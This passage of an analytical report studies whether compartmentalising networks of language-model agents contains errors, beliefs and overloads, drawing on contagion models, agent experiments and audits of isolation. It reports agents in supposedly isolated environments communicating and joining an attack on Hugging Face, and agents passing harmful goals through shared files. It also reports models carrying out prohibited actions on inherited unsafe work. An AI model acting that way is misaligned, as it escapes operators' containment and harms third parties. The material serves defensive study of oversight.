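The dense team that confined the belief also helped it take hold. If the firm had no teams and each agent's nine links led to random colleagues, every other agent would have, on average, about one contact among the four convinced agents, and the belief would probably spread no further.

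*Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) modelled how a belief spreads through a network of two equal communities. Each node had 20 links on average and adopted the belief once 40% of its neighbours held it. The initial believers were all in one community. With few links between the communities, the belief spread through the first but did not reach the second. With many links, it failed to spread even through the first, because members had too many unconvinced contacts outside. The belief spread through the whole network only when the number of links between the communities was intermediate.

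The word "optimal" in the title means best for spreading, so this range is the worst for containing a false belief. An operator who divides a thoroughly mixed network only moderately could allow a belief to spread everywhere when it would otherwise have died out.

In the simulations, beliefs that eventually reached everyone spread fastest near the middle of this range and much more slowly near either end. Reducing the number of outside links can therefore give the operator more time even when it isn't enough to stop the belief.

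Snyder, Cai and D'Souza (2020), in *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks*, calculated how many links between two modules a belief needs to spread from one to the other. In networks with the same adoption threshold and average number of links per node, between 20% and 26% of all links had to connect the two modules, depending on how unevenly links were distributed among the nodes. Below that level, the belief could not take over the second module, whichever nodes in the first module it started from.

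The reason is that no choice of starting nodes can do more than convince the entire first module. Suppose it does, and 20% of the links run between modules. A typical node in the second module then has four convinced neighbours out of 20, and needs about eight to adopt the belief. By chance, a few nodes have enough convinced neighbours to adopt it, which adds to the pressure on their own neighbours. Whether the belief keeps spreading depends on the share of links between modules. In one type of network, the spread stalled when that share was 17% and ran to completion at 24%.

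A belief took over its own module more easily when it started at the best-connected nodes. Protecting those nodes would therefore help prevent a takeover within a compartment. Once a belief has taken over a compartment, whether it also takes over the next one depends only on the number of outside links.

Only four of the firm's 184 links, or about 2%, run between teams, which is far below the critical range. A belief also has more difficulty crossing a ring than a pair of modules, because each module divides its outside links between two neighbours and at first only one of those has adopted the belief. When Snyder and colleagues simulated rings of three to ten modules, the belief reached the whole ring only if each module had at least about 25% of its links to each neighbour.

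These percentages are not safety limits for other systems. A belief would need far fewer links between modules to spread among agents that adopt it when 10% of their contacts hold it. Snyder and colleagues also point out that their theory ignores short loops. In real networks, a belief can reach the same node along several routes and get the reinforcement it needs, so fewer links between modules may be enough for it to spread.

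When Nematzadeh and colleagues scattered the initial believers across 160 communities, they again found that intermediate modularity gave the widest spread, as long as some communities began with more believers than others. The communities with more believers converted first and then helped convert their neighbours. When every community began with the same number, modularity made no difference, because they all converted at about the same time or not at all. Cutting links would therefore do little to stop a belief that already has enough supporters in every compartment to convert it.

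A complete cut stops a belief from crossing, but this model implies that it can also speed the belief's spread through a team that is already partly convinced. Suppose an agent has six contacts in its own team and four outside, and only three of them, all teammates, are convinced. Then 30% of its contacts hold the belief, which is below the threshold. If the operator cuts the outside links, the share rises to three out of six, or 50%, and the agent adopts the belief. Conventions among AI agents can spread in a similar way once enough agents adopt them, though the share needed may be different.

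### Comparing infection and persuasion on the same networks

Infections and beliefs respond differently to the same divisions. *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) simulated the spread of a disease and a behaviour on 580 real social networks from 65 animal species. The disease could pass through any contact with an infected animal, but an animal became likely to copy the behaviour only when a large share of its contacts had adopted it. The study set the two to spread equally fast on random networks of the same size and density as the real ones, then measured how long each took to reach 75% of the animals in the real networks.

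In networks with many strongly separated communities, the disease spread more slowly and the behaviour spread faster. With few communities, the strength of the separation made no difference to either. Dividing a network to slow simple errors could therefore make errors that depend on agreement spread more easily.

The effect was modest. The type of contagion and network structure together explained only about 14% of the variation in spreading times, and differences between species accounted for much of the rest. The simulation had no recovery, so it measured how much division delays an outbreak, not whether it stops one. Each animal also had a small chance of adopting the behaviour without copying another, which may have helped it appear in new groups without spreading between them.

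### Overload and the need for an outlet

Unlike an infected node, which can infect others and stay infected, a node that sheds load has less left to carry. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load shedding with a version of the sandpile, a standard model of cascades in physics. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on random nodes. When a node has as many grains as links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may make some of the neighbours topple too. A small fraction of the grains disappears along the way, so the sand doesn't build up forever.

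A simulation joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Each node had three links inside its own network and a probability p of having one link to the other. A cascade counted as large if it toppled more than half of a network's nodes. Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075, which increased the number of links between the networks from about one to about 150, cut the chance of a large cascade in either network by 70%. Raising p further made large cascades more likely again.

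The first links help because they give excess load somewhere to go. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one more on average, so a cascade is balanced between dying out and growing. When p is 0.075, each toppling causes an average of about 0.98 more in the same network and 0.02 in the other. The drop from 1 to 0.98 adds up over a cascade of a thousand topplings. The load that crosses usually does little damage, because most cascades in the other network are small.

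With many links between networks, load that has left one can easily come back, and more arrives from cascades that began in a neighboring network. Each new link also lets the nodes at its ends hold more load, so they have more to release when they topple.

Cascades of up to about 50 topplings were rarest when the networks had no links between them, because nothing could spill over from a neighboring network. But the largest cascades were more frequent in isolated networks than in those with a moderate number of links, because a growing cascade had no outlet. Brummitt and colleagues compare this to forest management, where putting out every small fire leaves more fuel for a large one. An operator who judged isolation by the number of minor incidents would miss the increased risk of large ones.

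The whole system did not benefit in the same way as its parts. As Brummitt and colleagues added links between the networks, the largest cascades across both networks combined grew slightly, mainly because the new links added capacity. When they instead converted internal links into links between the networks, these cascades did not grow significantly.

They also simulated cascades on two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. Each grid's largest cascades were smaller with the eight links than without them, and smaller still with 16. But the benefit depends on how often the neighbouring grid receives new load. With 16 links, the cascades that one grid sent across became as large as the other grid's own when the first received new load 15 times as often as the second. With eight links, this happened only when the difference was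 more than twentyfold. Fewer links therefore make sense between a compartment and a neighbour that often overloads.

The sandpile model leaves out the laws that govern how electricity flows. The researchers also compared only networks that were separate or connected throughout, so they did not test cutting the links during a cascade. A cut then would protect the other network from further load, but it would also trap the remaining load in the network where the cascade began.

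Agents can overload one another with requests. Suppose each of the firm's teams can handle 100 requests an hour and normally receives 80, and that any team can do another's work. If the data team receives 130 requests an hour, it can pass the extra 30 to the other three teams, which have room for 60. If the firm has isolated the data team, that team's backlog grows by 30 requests every hour.

The cut can also overload the teams it is meant to protect. If the firm isolates the data team because of a wrong figure and redirects that team's usual 80 requests an hour to the other three, each of them receives about 107 an hour. The wrong figure is contained, but all three healthy teams start to fall behind. The firm could avoid this only by keeping more spare capacity in each team or refusing some of the work while the data team is isolated.

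The second premise is therefore most reliable for infections and for beliefs that have not yet crossed the link. For overloads, it is true only in the sense that load cannot cross a closed link.

| Process | Partial division | Complete cut |
|---|---|---|
| Infection (simple contagion) | Lowers R* in proportion to the outward transmissions it prevents. Rules out wide spread only if R* falls below one, which is difficult with large compartments. | Stops further crossing. Agents already affected stay affected, including any outside the compartment. |
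| Persuasion (complex contagion) | Can help a belief to take hold and spread if many outside links remain. Stops it at the boundary below a critical share of links, which was 20% to 26% in the model of Snyder and colleagues. | Stops further crossing, but can tip undecided agents inside by removing their unconvinced contacts. |
| Overload | A moderate number of links makes large cascades within a compartment less likely by providing an outlet. Too many make them more likely again. | Keeps load from crossing and reduces small cascades, but makes large ones inside more likely. Work diverted from the compartment can overload the others. |

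## How errors and conventions spread among language-model agents

The comparison of infection, persuasion and overload came from research on other systems, so the second premise also needs evidence from AI agents. In experiments, a single bad message is often enough to spoil the work of the agents that depend on it, much like an infection. Conventions and opinions usually need several contacts to spread. Some errors arise separately in different groups of agents that run on the same model, so cutting the links between groups cannot stop them.

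### How many contacts it takes to persuade an agent

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how an agent responds to its contacts. They told Mistral 7B, a small open model, to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. They asked 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts followed, up to 155, and the number of supporters among them.

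How readily agents shared a post depended heavily on which post it was. When one of three contacts had shared a post about the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. It shared each of the other three posts, on migration and defunding the police, at most 23% of the time. Among agents with few contacts, the gun post spread almost like an infection, since one contact sharing it was usually enough, while the other posts usually needed more contacts to share them. In a network of 1,000 agents averaging two links each, the gun post reached about 73% of agents when fewer than 2% had shared it at the start. The reach of the other posts grew only gradually as the number of initial sharers rose.

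The number of contacts also affected whether an agent shared a post. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same proportion, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had shared it, and an agent with 152 contacts did so once between 12 and 18 had. These agents don't respond to a fixed number or a fixed proportion of sharers, so the 40% threshold in the earlier models of persuasion is at best a rough guide to their behavior.

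Repeated exposure makes persuasion easier. In the simulations, an agent that declined to share a post decided again whenever another contact shared it. If f(m, k) is the chance that it shares when m of its k contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by that point is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Five exposures with a 10% chance each add up to 41%.

This suggests a drawback of small compartments. Although they limit how far an infection can grow, they give each outside contact more influence. In the firm, only one of a bridge's ten contacts is outside its team, and one sharer among ten contacts would hardly ever persuade it. In a team of three, a bridge would have two teammates and one outside contact, and one sharer among three contacts can be enough.

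Baumann and Starnini tested one model and one prompt, and none of their networks was modular. Their agents had no memory and saw only a count of supporters.

### Conventions and committed minorities

A convention is a choice that works only if others make it too, such as a name for a shared file. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form. Two agents meet, and each picks a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. The agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

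Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated this game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents and eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". Because querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, they used policies that some of them had earlier extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each agent remembers up to five recent meetings, which allows 1,365 possible memories, and the policy gives the probability of choosing each word for each memory.

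The study compared four networks. In the fully mixed one, every agent could meet every other. In the sparsest, each agent had exactly four partners. In the other two, each agent had at least four partners. One of these had a few hubs with up to 100 partners in a population of 10,000, while the other had its links spread more evenly.

For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest in the fully mixed population and slowest with four partners each. The largest delay was with QwQ, whose agents took about twelve times as long with four partners as in the mixed population for one pair of words. The delay shrank quickly when agents had more partners. With 16 each, QwQ agents took no more than 1.8 times as long as in the mixed population for any pair. Llama showed no consistent order, and for three pairs of words its order was the reverse of the other models'.

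Part of the delay came from agents keeping the same partners throughout. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every meeting, but kept each agent's number of links the same, the agents typically reached agreement 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. They infer that lasting neighbourhoods preserve local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population. Compartments, whose members deal mostly with one another, might preserve separate conventions for even longer, but the study did not test them.

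Fixed neighbourhoods could also make agreement possible. Large Llama populations never settled on either "young" or "old" when fully mixed, but they always did in the two networks where agents had fairly equal numbers of links. Reshuffling the agents' partners removed this effect.

Passaro and colleagues tested how easily a convention could be overturned. They started 10,000 agents in agreement on one of two words, then committed some of them to using the other word at every meeting. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of the runs. In the network with large hubs, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest links. Committed agents at hubs had more chances to influence others because hubs took part in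 far more meetings.

The table gives the median critical share for randomly placed agents. The preferred word is the one that usually wins in a fully mixed population.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Four partners each | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred word | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | other word | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | preferred word | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | other word | 10.2% | 26.2% |
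| QwQ-32B | preferred word | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | other word | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred word | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | other word | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Committed agents could overturn a convention more easily in GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations when each agent had only a few partners. For QwQ, this was clearly true only of the less preferred word. Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn when agents had few partners, and its other words showed no significant difference. Some of these other words were so unstable that between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn them.

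Tipping resembles complex contagion, since a minority of committed agents usually has little effect until it is large enough to convert everybody. Fewer links may therefore not always make a population safer. An agent with only four partners may meet committed agents often enough to change its choice, even when they are rare in the population as a whole.

They also don't show that bridges need the most protection. The firm's bridges have only one more link than its other agents, so they are not hubs. A coordinating agent that deals with everyone would be a hub, and a convention could be changed much more effectively from there.

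Compartments could also make local takeovers easier. A critical share of 16% means 1,600 agents in a population of 10,000, but only two in a team of ten. The critical share may differ in small teams, but an attacker who controls two agents might be able to convert one team even when converting the whole firm would take many more.

### Rearranging the same number of links

Comparing sparse and dense networks does not separate the effect of the number of links from that of their arrangement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, kept the number of links constant by giving every agent exactly three partners. They ran the naming game with 16 agents, ten possible letters and eight networks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths because they were more centralised or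 had tightly linked neighbourhoods.

More rival conventions survived in the centralised and clustered networks. Agents in tightly linked neighbourhoods coordinated more successfully than those that connected different parts of the network, probably because an agent between groups with different conventions cannot match both with one letter. This is encouraging for containment, since a convention can stay local even when all the links remain open. But the firm's bridging agents could spend much of their time dealing with incompatible conventions.

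Agents that remembered more meetings took longer to settle on a convention in the networks with short paths, but settled sooner in the centralised networks, where they ended up with several conventions instead of one. An operator who sees a divided system become stable should therefore not assume that its compartments agree.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) directly compared divided and undivided networks. Ten agents running the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 played six games for 20 rounds each. The four networks each had 40 links, and a link let one agent see another's past choices. One network had two communities joined by a bridge, another mixed the agents thoroughly, a third had a hub, and the last gave every agent the same number of links.

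In three of the games, each agent's own interest conflicted with the group's. In one, every token that an agent contributed to a common pool returned half a token to each of the ten agents, so the contributor lost half a token while the group received five. Agents in the divided network earned the least in all three games, 13% to 33% less than those in the best network. The network's arrangement made no significant difference in the two games that rewarded agreement, and it changed the results by less than 2% in a game about exploring an unknown option.

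Ilami and Heydari favour the explanation that agents in each community copied one another's selfish choices, while the bridge brought in too little from outside to correct them. They caution that the divided network differed from the others in several ways at once, so they cannot attribute the loss to modularity alone.

Removing links had a different effect from rearranging them. In the token game, groups earned most when agents could not see one another's choices, and about 40% less when all choices were visible. An operator who isolates a community reduces copying, but also removes any outside influence that might have corrected its errors. Ilami and Heydari did not cut the bridge, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

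### When the same error arises in every compartment

Agents in both communities could have arrived at the selfish choices in the token game without any influence across the bridge, because they had the same model and the same incentives. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a shared cause produces the same fault in several places. Closing links does not prevent such failures, because the fault does not spread through them.

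Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found a similar problem with factual beliefs. Dhayalkar gave eight small open models a claim, a starting level of confidence in it and another agent's confidence, and measured how each model revised its own. Across 73,080 measurements, the models often did not move towards the other agent's confidence. When the two disagreed strongly, between 5% and 24% of revisions, depending on the model, moved away from it.

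Small biases in these exchanges added up. Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents on 27 networks, ranging from networks with disconnected parts to densely linked ones. For four of the eight models, populations usually came to believe false claims. The network's connectivity explained practically none of the variation in final average belief. Results were similar in real groups of twelve agents. On false claims, changing the network moved the group's final confidence by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

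If these results carry over to compartments, two teams running the same model could reach the same false belief after the links between them had closed. The operator might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have, but greater size did not reliably prevent false beliefs. Populations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted them, while populations of the 3-billion-parameter version did not.

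Committed agents had less influence in Dhayalkar's study than in the naming game. Making 10% of the population stick to a high level of confidence moved the final average by at most 15 percentage points, though it often prevented the others from agreeing. This may be because the naming game rewards agents for matching their partners, while Dhayalkar only asked agents how confident they were.

Other evidence on the effect of network structure is also mixed. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the network did not change how much agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Passaro and colleagues found that the network affected speed and resistance to attack, but rarely which convention won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached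 agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

These findings are compatible if a model's own biases mostly determine the final state of an undisturbed population, while the network affects how long the population takes to reach that state and how easily committed agents can change it. Compartments would then help more against a fault that enters at one point than against one that the model itself produces.

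### Bad messages in a chain of work

Agents in business systems more often hand work to one another than vote on a belief. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted such handovers in 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. Some messages arrived late, incomplete, altered or out of date, and others never arrived. Of the 15,882 disruptions that took effect, 80% ended in a failed task. The receiving agent often had only one source for what it needed, so one bad message could be enough to cause a failure, just as one exposure can be enough in simple contagion.

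One experiment compared three arrangements of agents. In the sequential one, a planner instructs a worker, whose results go to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat one adds a direct path from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the results and makes the decision. The flat arrangement succeeded in 53% of the disrupted runs, and the other two in about 3%.

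In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat arrangement recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while changing the language model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5%. The flat arrangement helped because its extra path carried a second copy of the worker's results. It raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when a message containing those results disappeared, but by less than one point when the disruption came before the worker had any results to send.

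Closing a link to contain an error affects the agents beyond it much as losing a message does. In the website administration tasks, losing the worker's results reduced success to zero in the two arrangements without a second path, but left it at 94% or more in the flat one. Isolating the data team could stop a wrong figure but still leave the firm without a usable report, because the writers have no other source of figures.

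The firm could keep a second source that the writing team can consult while the data team is isolated. That source has to be independent of the fault, so a backup folder that the data team can also edit would be of little use. Zhou and colleagues tested a recovery procedure that rejects faulty evidence and obtains it again. The procedure rescued all 18 sequential runs when the fault affected only the original message, but none when the fault affected every path to the evidence.

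Agents sometimes recovered by looking again. In 110 of the administration runs, the worker lost a table of data partway through the task. It later received another table in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 all failed.

Lost messages are also easier to notice than wrong ones. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by the loss of the worker's results. An operator may therefore notice the disruption from cutting a connection sooner than the error that made the cut necessary.

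In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) seem at first to contradict the result on hierarchies. They put one faulty agent into six existing systems, each with two to five agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next.

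The labels mean different things in the two studies, however. In the hierarchical teams that Huang and colleagues tested, a senior agent receives several versions of an answer from agents that also talk to one another, while the supervisor in the later study depends on a single worker. In the flat teams of the 2024 study, all agents exchange messages in both directions. The flat workflow in the 2026 study is a chain with one extra path. In both studies, the final agent in the best-performing arrangement received a second version of the information.

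The damage also depended on the task. One faulty agent reduced performance by about 23% in writing code but only about 5% in translation, where small errors matter less. Adding an agent to review messages and instructing the others to challenge what they received recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems. If a firm's compartments contain chains of agents, such checks inside each compartment could reduce the number of errors that reach its boundary.

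None of these experiments tested overload directly. The nearest evidence is that 73% of the runs failed when Zhou and colleagues made a message miss its deadline. That suggests how an overloaded agent could harm the agents that depend on it, but the researchers imposed the delay rather than letting a backlog cause it.

### Communities on Moltbook and a more direct test

Hundreds of thousands of agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, already form communities with a strongly hierarchical pattern of interaction, according to studies that Passaro and colleagues cite. This is a good reason to doubt predictions that assume every agent meets every other. It may also give a few very active agents the kind of influence that hubs had in the naming game.

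The communities are not evidence that division contains faults. A topic might stay within one community because other agents have no interest in it, even if it could reach them. Two communities might also share an error because their agents run on the same model or read the same website. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to introduce a known fault, trace it from agent to agent, and see what changes when they close the links.

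Ilami and Heydari compared divided and undivided groups without planting a fault, while Zhou and colleagues planted faults in small workflows that had no compartments. An experiment the size of the firm could plant faults in both a divided and an undivided network. The divided network would use the firm's ring of four teams. The undivided one would have the same number of links, 184, placed at random, so agents in both would average 9.2 links.

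The researchers would give one agent a wrong figure and count how many agents used it after each round. In half of the runs, they would isolate ten agents around the source after a fixed number of rounds. This would require cutting two links in the divided network, compared with about 71 for a typical group of ten in the random one. They could then repeat the test with agents committed to a false belief, and with more requests than one team can handle.

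The experiment would also need runs without a planted fault, to show how often the same error appears in several teams on its own. Repeating those runs with a different model in each team would show how often teams make the same errors because they share a model.

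## Links that are not on the map

Closing two links isolates a team only if it has no other links. The argument's third premise is that the operator knows every path by which one agent can affect another. A diagram of which agents message each other can leave out the files, tools and services they share, and a fault can spread through any of these even after the links are closed.

### A compartment is what the infrastructure enforces

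The firm's diagram shows 184 links. Suppose all 40 agents can also read and write files in one folder, which the firm set up to hold templates. Any agent can then pass information to any other through the folder, so it links all 780 possible pairs of agents. An ordinary data agent is five steps from an ordinary checker on the diagram, but only one step away through the folder.

Even if the firm closes all four links between teams, the folder connects the whole network. Restricting the folder to one agent in each team would not change that, because the other members could still pass things to and from that agent.

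The folder can also lead an operator to underestimate how far a fault will spread. In the earlier example where R* was 0.6, each affected agent passed the fault to 0.1 agents in other compartments. If each passes it to another 0.1 through a hidden link, R* is 1.2 and the fault can spread widely. An operator working from the diagram would still calculate 0.6. They would expect closing every link on the diagram to reduce R* to zero, but it would still be 0.6.

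The firm has a compartment only if something in its infrastructure, such as a file permission or a network rule, prevents the agents inside from affecting those outside. Separate task lists don't do this, and neither does telling the data agents to leave the folder alone, since they could still open it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, uses the same test and defines the relevant boundary as "the one enforced by tools and infrastructure".

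### Five boundaries to check

Jing and colleagues sort research on agent safety by five boundaries around an agent. Their survey covers isolating agents in general, but the boundaries also work as a checklist for hidden links. The table applies them to the firm.

| Boundary | What it should keep apart | How it could join two of the firm's teams |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's requests and the higher-ranking instructions of the system's developers | A manager copies the data team's wrong figure into a request to the client team |
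| Agent and tool | The results a tool returns and the agent's own decisions | Two teams use one database, and either can change its entries |
| Agent and execution | A plan and the action that carries it out | Code that one team runs alters a setting on a server that another team uses |
| Agent and agent | One agent's contribution and a command that others obey | Agents in two teams draw on one shared memory |
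| System and environment | Outside content and trusted instructions | One team publishes a report on a website, and another later reads it as an independent source |

A map of messages covers only part of one row of the table. The link in the last row is the hardest to close, because the firm doesn't control the website and can only restrict which agents may write to the outside world and which may read from it.

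Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract that sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored information may pass through it. A transfer across the boundary violates the contract only if it exceeds one of those limits. For example, such a contract could allow a writing agent to read a figure in the shared folder, but the agent would violate it by obeying a command found there, because the file would have gained the authority of an instruction.

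This rule works better against attacks than against honest mistakes. A wrong figure from the data team is the same kind of data as a correct one and has the same authority, so it can spread through the whole firm without breaking any contract. The operator therefore needs to know about permitted paths as well as forbidden ones.

Shared memory can create an unmapped link without anybody intending it. Isolation research often deals with attackers, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example without one. An agent helps a research group with its experiments and records one user's preferred methods in a shared knowledge base. When a colleague later asks about the group's work, the agent may summarise those notes and reveal unpublished plans. It stores whatever improves its performance and cannot tell which notes are safe to share.

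Closing one such path can leave another open. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another user. Dividing the memory, filtering entries by owner or checking ownership before use could each prevent this. But in another study the survey covers, researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory interface, and some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

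Stored information also outlasts the agent that wrote it. If a data agent saves a wrong figure in the morning and the firm isolates the agent's team at noon, a writing agent can still read the figure in the afternoon. To isolate the team properly, the firm has to cut off the team's access to the folder and deal with the files already there.

### An audit of agents meant to work separately

Wu and colleagues looked for hidden links in software that developers use to test agents. They examined 14 deployment cases across 15 public repositories, covering agents for coding, web browsing, mobile apps and business tasks. The tests give each agent its own task, so one run should not affect another. The researchers read the configurations and ran five small experiments, and found links between some of the runs.

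Other setups kept their runs apart, so the hidden links were avoidable. Two systems put each run in its own container, a standard way of separating programs on one computer. Information could pass between containers in one system but not in the other, because their networks were set up differently. A designer who checked only that each run had its own container would have judged the two systems equally safe.

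Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated test environments communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A hidden link does harm only if the agent at the other end acts on what arrives. To test whether agents do, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios around tasks such as incident response, software releases and medical communication. In one condition an agent received a normal task, and in another it inherited unsafe work that a different agent had left unfinished, with an instruction to continue. They counted harm only when the agent itself carried out a prohibited action.

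The four models in the main comparison caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with inherited work. When the researchers requested the harmful actions directly, the models carried out 10–90% of them. Each model's rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher with inherited work than with direct requests. Good behaviour on a team's usual tasks is therefore weak evidence of how its agents would treat something that reached them through an unmapped path.

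However, a model with weakened safeguards wrote the inherited work, and the researchers inserted it into the agents' histories, so it may differ from what agents would naturally pass to one another. The researchers also ran each scenario only once per model and condition. If a model causes no harm in 20 normal tasks, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 14%.

The audit showed that information could travel between some runs, and the scenarios showed that a single recipient would often act on unsafe work. The study did not observe a full chain, in which an agent finds a path for itself, passes unsafe work along it and so leads a second agent to affect a third. The results support the claim that premise 3 can fail, but they don't show how far a fault would spread when it does.

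### Testing the map

Wu and colleagues suggest a direct test for hidden links. The operator creates a new piece of information, called a marker, in one run and checks whether another run can read it, both at the same time and afterwards. The firm could do this for each of the 12 ordered pairs of teams, using every tool the agents have. Ten compartments would need 90 tests per tool. A link exists if the marker arrives, but a failed attempt rules out only the route the firm tried.

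The firm would also have to repeat the tests. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent workflow may combine a model, a retrieval system, outside tools and other services maintained by different parties. Documentation often becomes outdated, even in systems without AI. If two of the firm's suppliers moved their data to the same storage service, they could connect two teams without any change at the firm.

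Blocking all communication by default and opening only the paths the firm needs would make the map more reliable, because the infrastructure would enforce it. If a link were missing from the map, people would then usually notice an interrupted task instead of overlooking an open path. An agent could still misuse an open path, and a mistake in the settings could leave open a path that should be blocked.

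### When the same fault appears without a link

Even a perfect map would not guarantee containment, because common-mode failures can occur without any link between agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid and colleagues list a shared base model, training history and prompt as causes of these failures, which they distinguish from conformity, in which agents influence one another.

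Suppose a system has ten compartments, and each has a 5% chance of a fault in any trial. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If every fault comes from one model that all the compartments share, all ten fail together in 5% of trials.

| | Independent faults | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed compartments per trial | 0.5 | 0.5 |
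| Trials with at least one failure | 40% | 5% |
| Trials with three or more failures | 1.2% | 5% |
| Trials in which all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

An operator who tracks only the average number of failures cannot tell these systems apart. Even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk of total failure. If each of ten compartments fails in 5% of trials, and a shared fault takes down all ten in 1% of trials while the remaining failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about a hundred billion times what it would be if every failure were independent.

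If the compartments shared a cause of failure, an operator who closed them one at a time would find the same fault in each and end up shutting down the whole system.

A shared service can be either a hidden link or a common cause of failure, depending on where the fault begins. If an agent on the data team enters a wrong figure in a database and an agent on the writing team reads it, the database has linked the two teams, and blocking the data team's access early enough would have protected the writers. If the database supplier made the error, both teams read it independently, and isolating one team does not protect the other.

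### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model in each compartment, rather than a shared one, helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A firm that picks the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

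Models also tend to make the same mistakes on specialised tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 12 developers. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. All 15 models missed the same five questions, or 1.6% of the test. If their errors were independent, all 15 would miss only about one question in three billion, the product of their individual error rates.

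One of those five questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous, so the result reflects less badly on the models. It is just as relevant to compartments, though, because a missing document would also mislead several of the firm's teams at once.

In medicine, *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed the same 11. On average, any two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent. This modest difference suggests that much of the overlap came from how often the systems failed overall.

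The way researchers score answers can also change the size of the effect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 between their results under one scoring method and 0.21 under another. For two compartments that each fail with probability p, a correlation of φ makes the chance that both fail

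p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If two compartments each have a 5% chance of failing and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of trials. A correlation of 0.21 raises this to 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.43 raises it to 2.3%. If the same correlations applied to agents' faults, two teams using different companies' models would fail together five to nine times as often as a firm that assumed independence would calculate.

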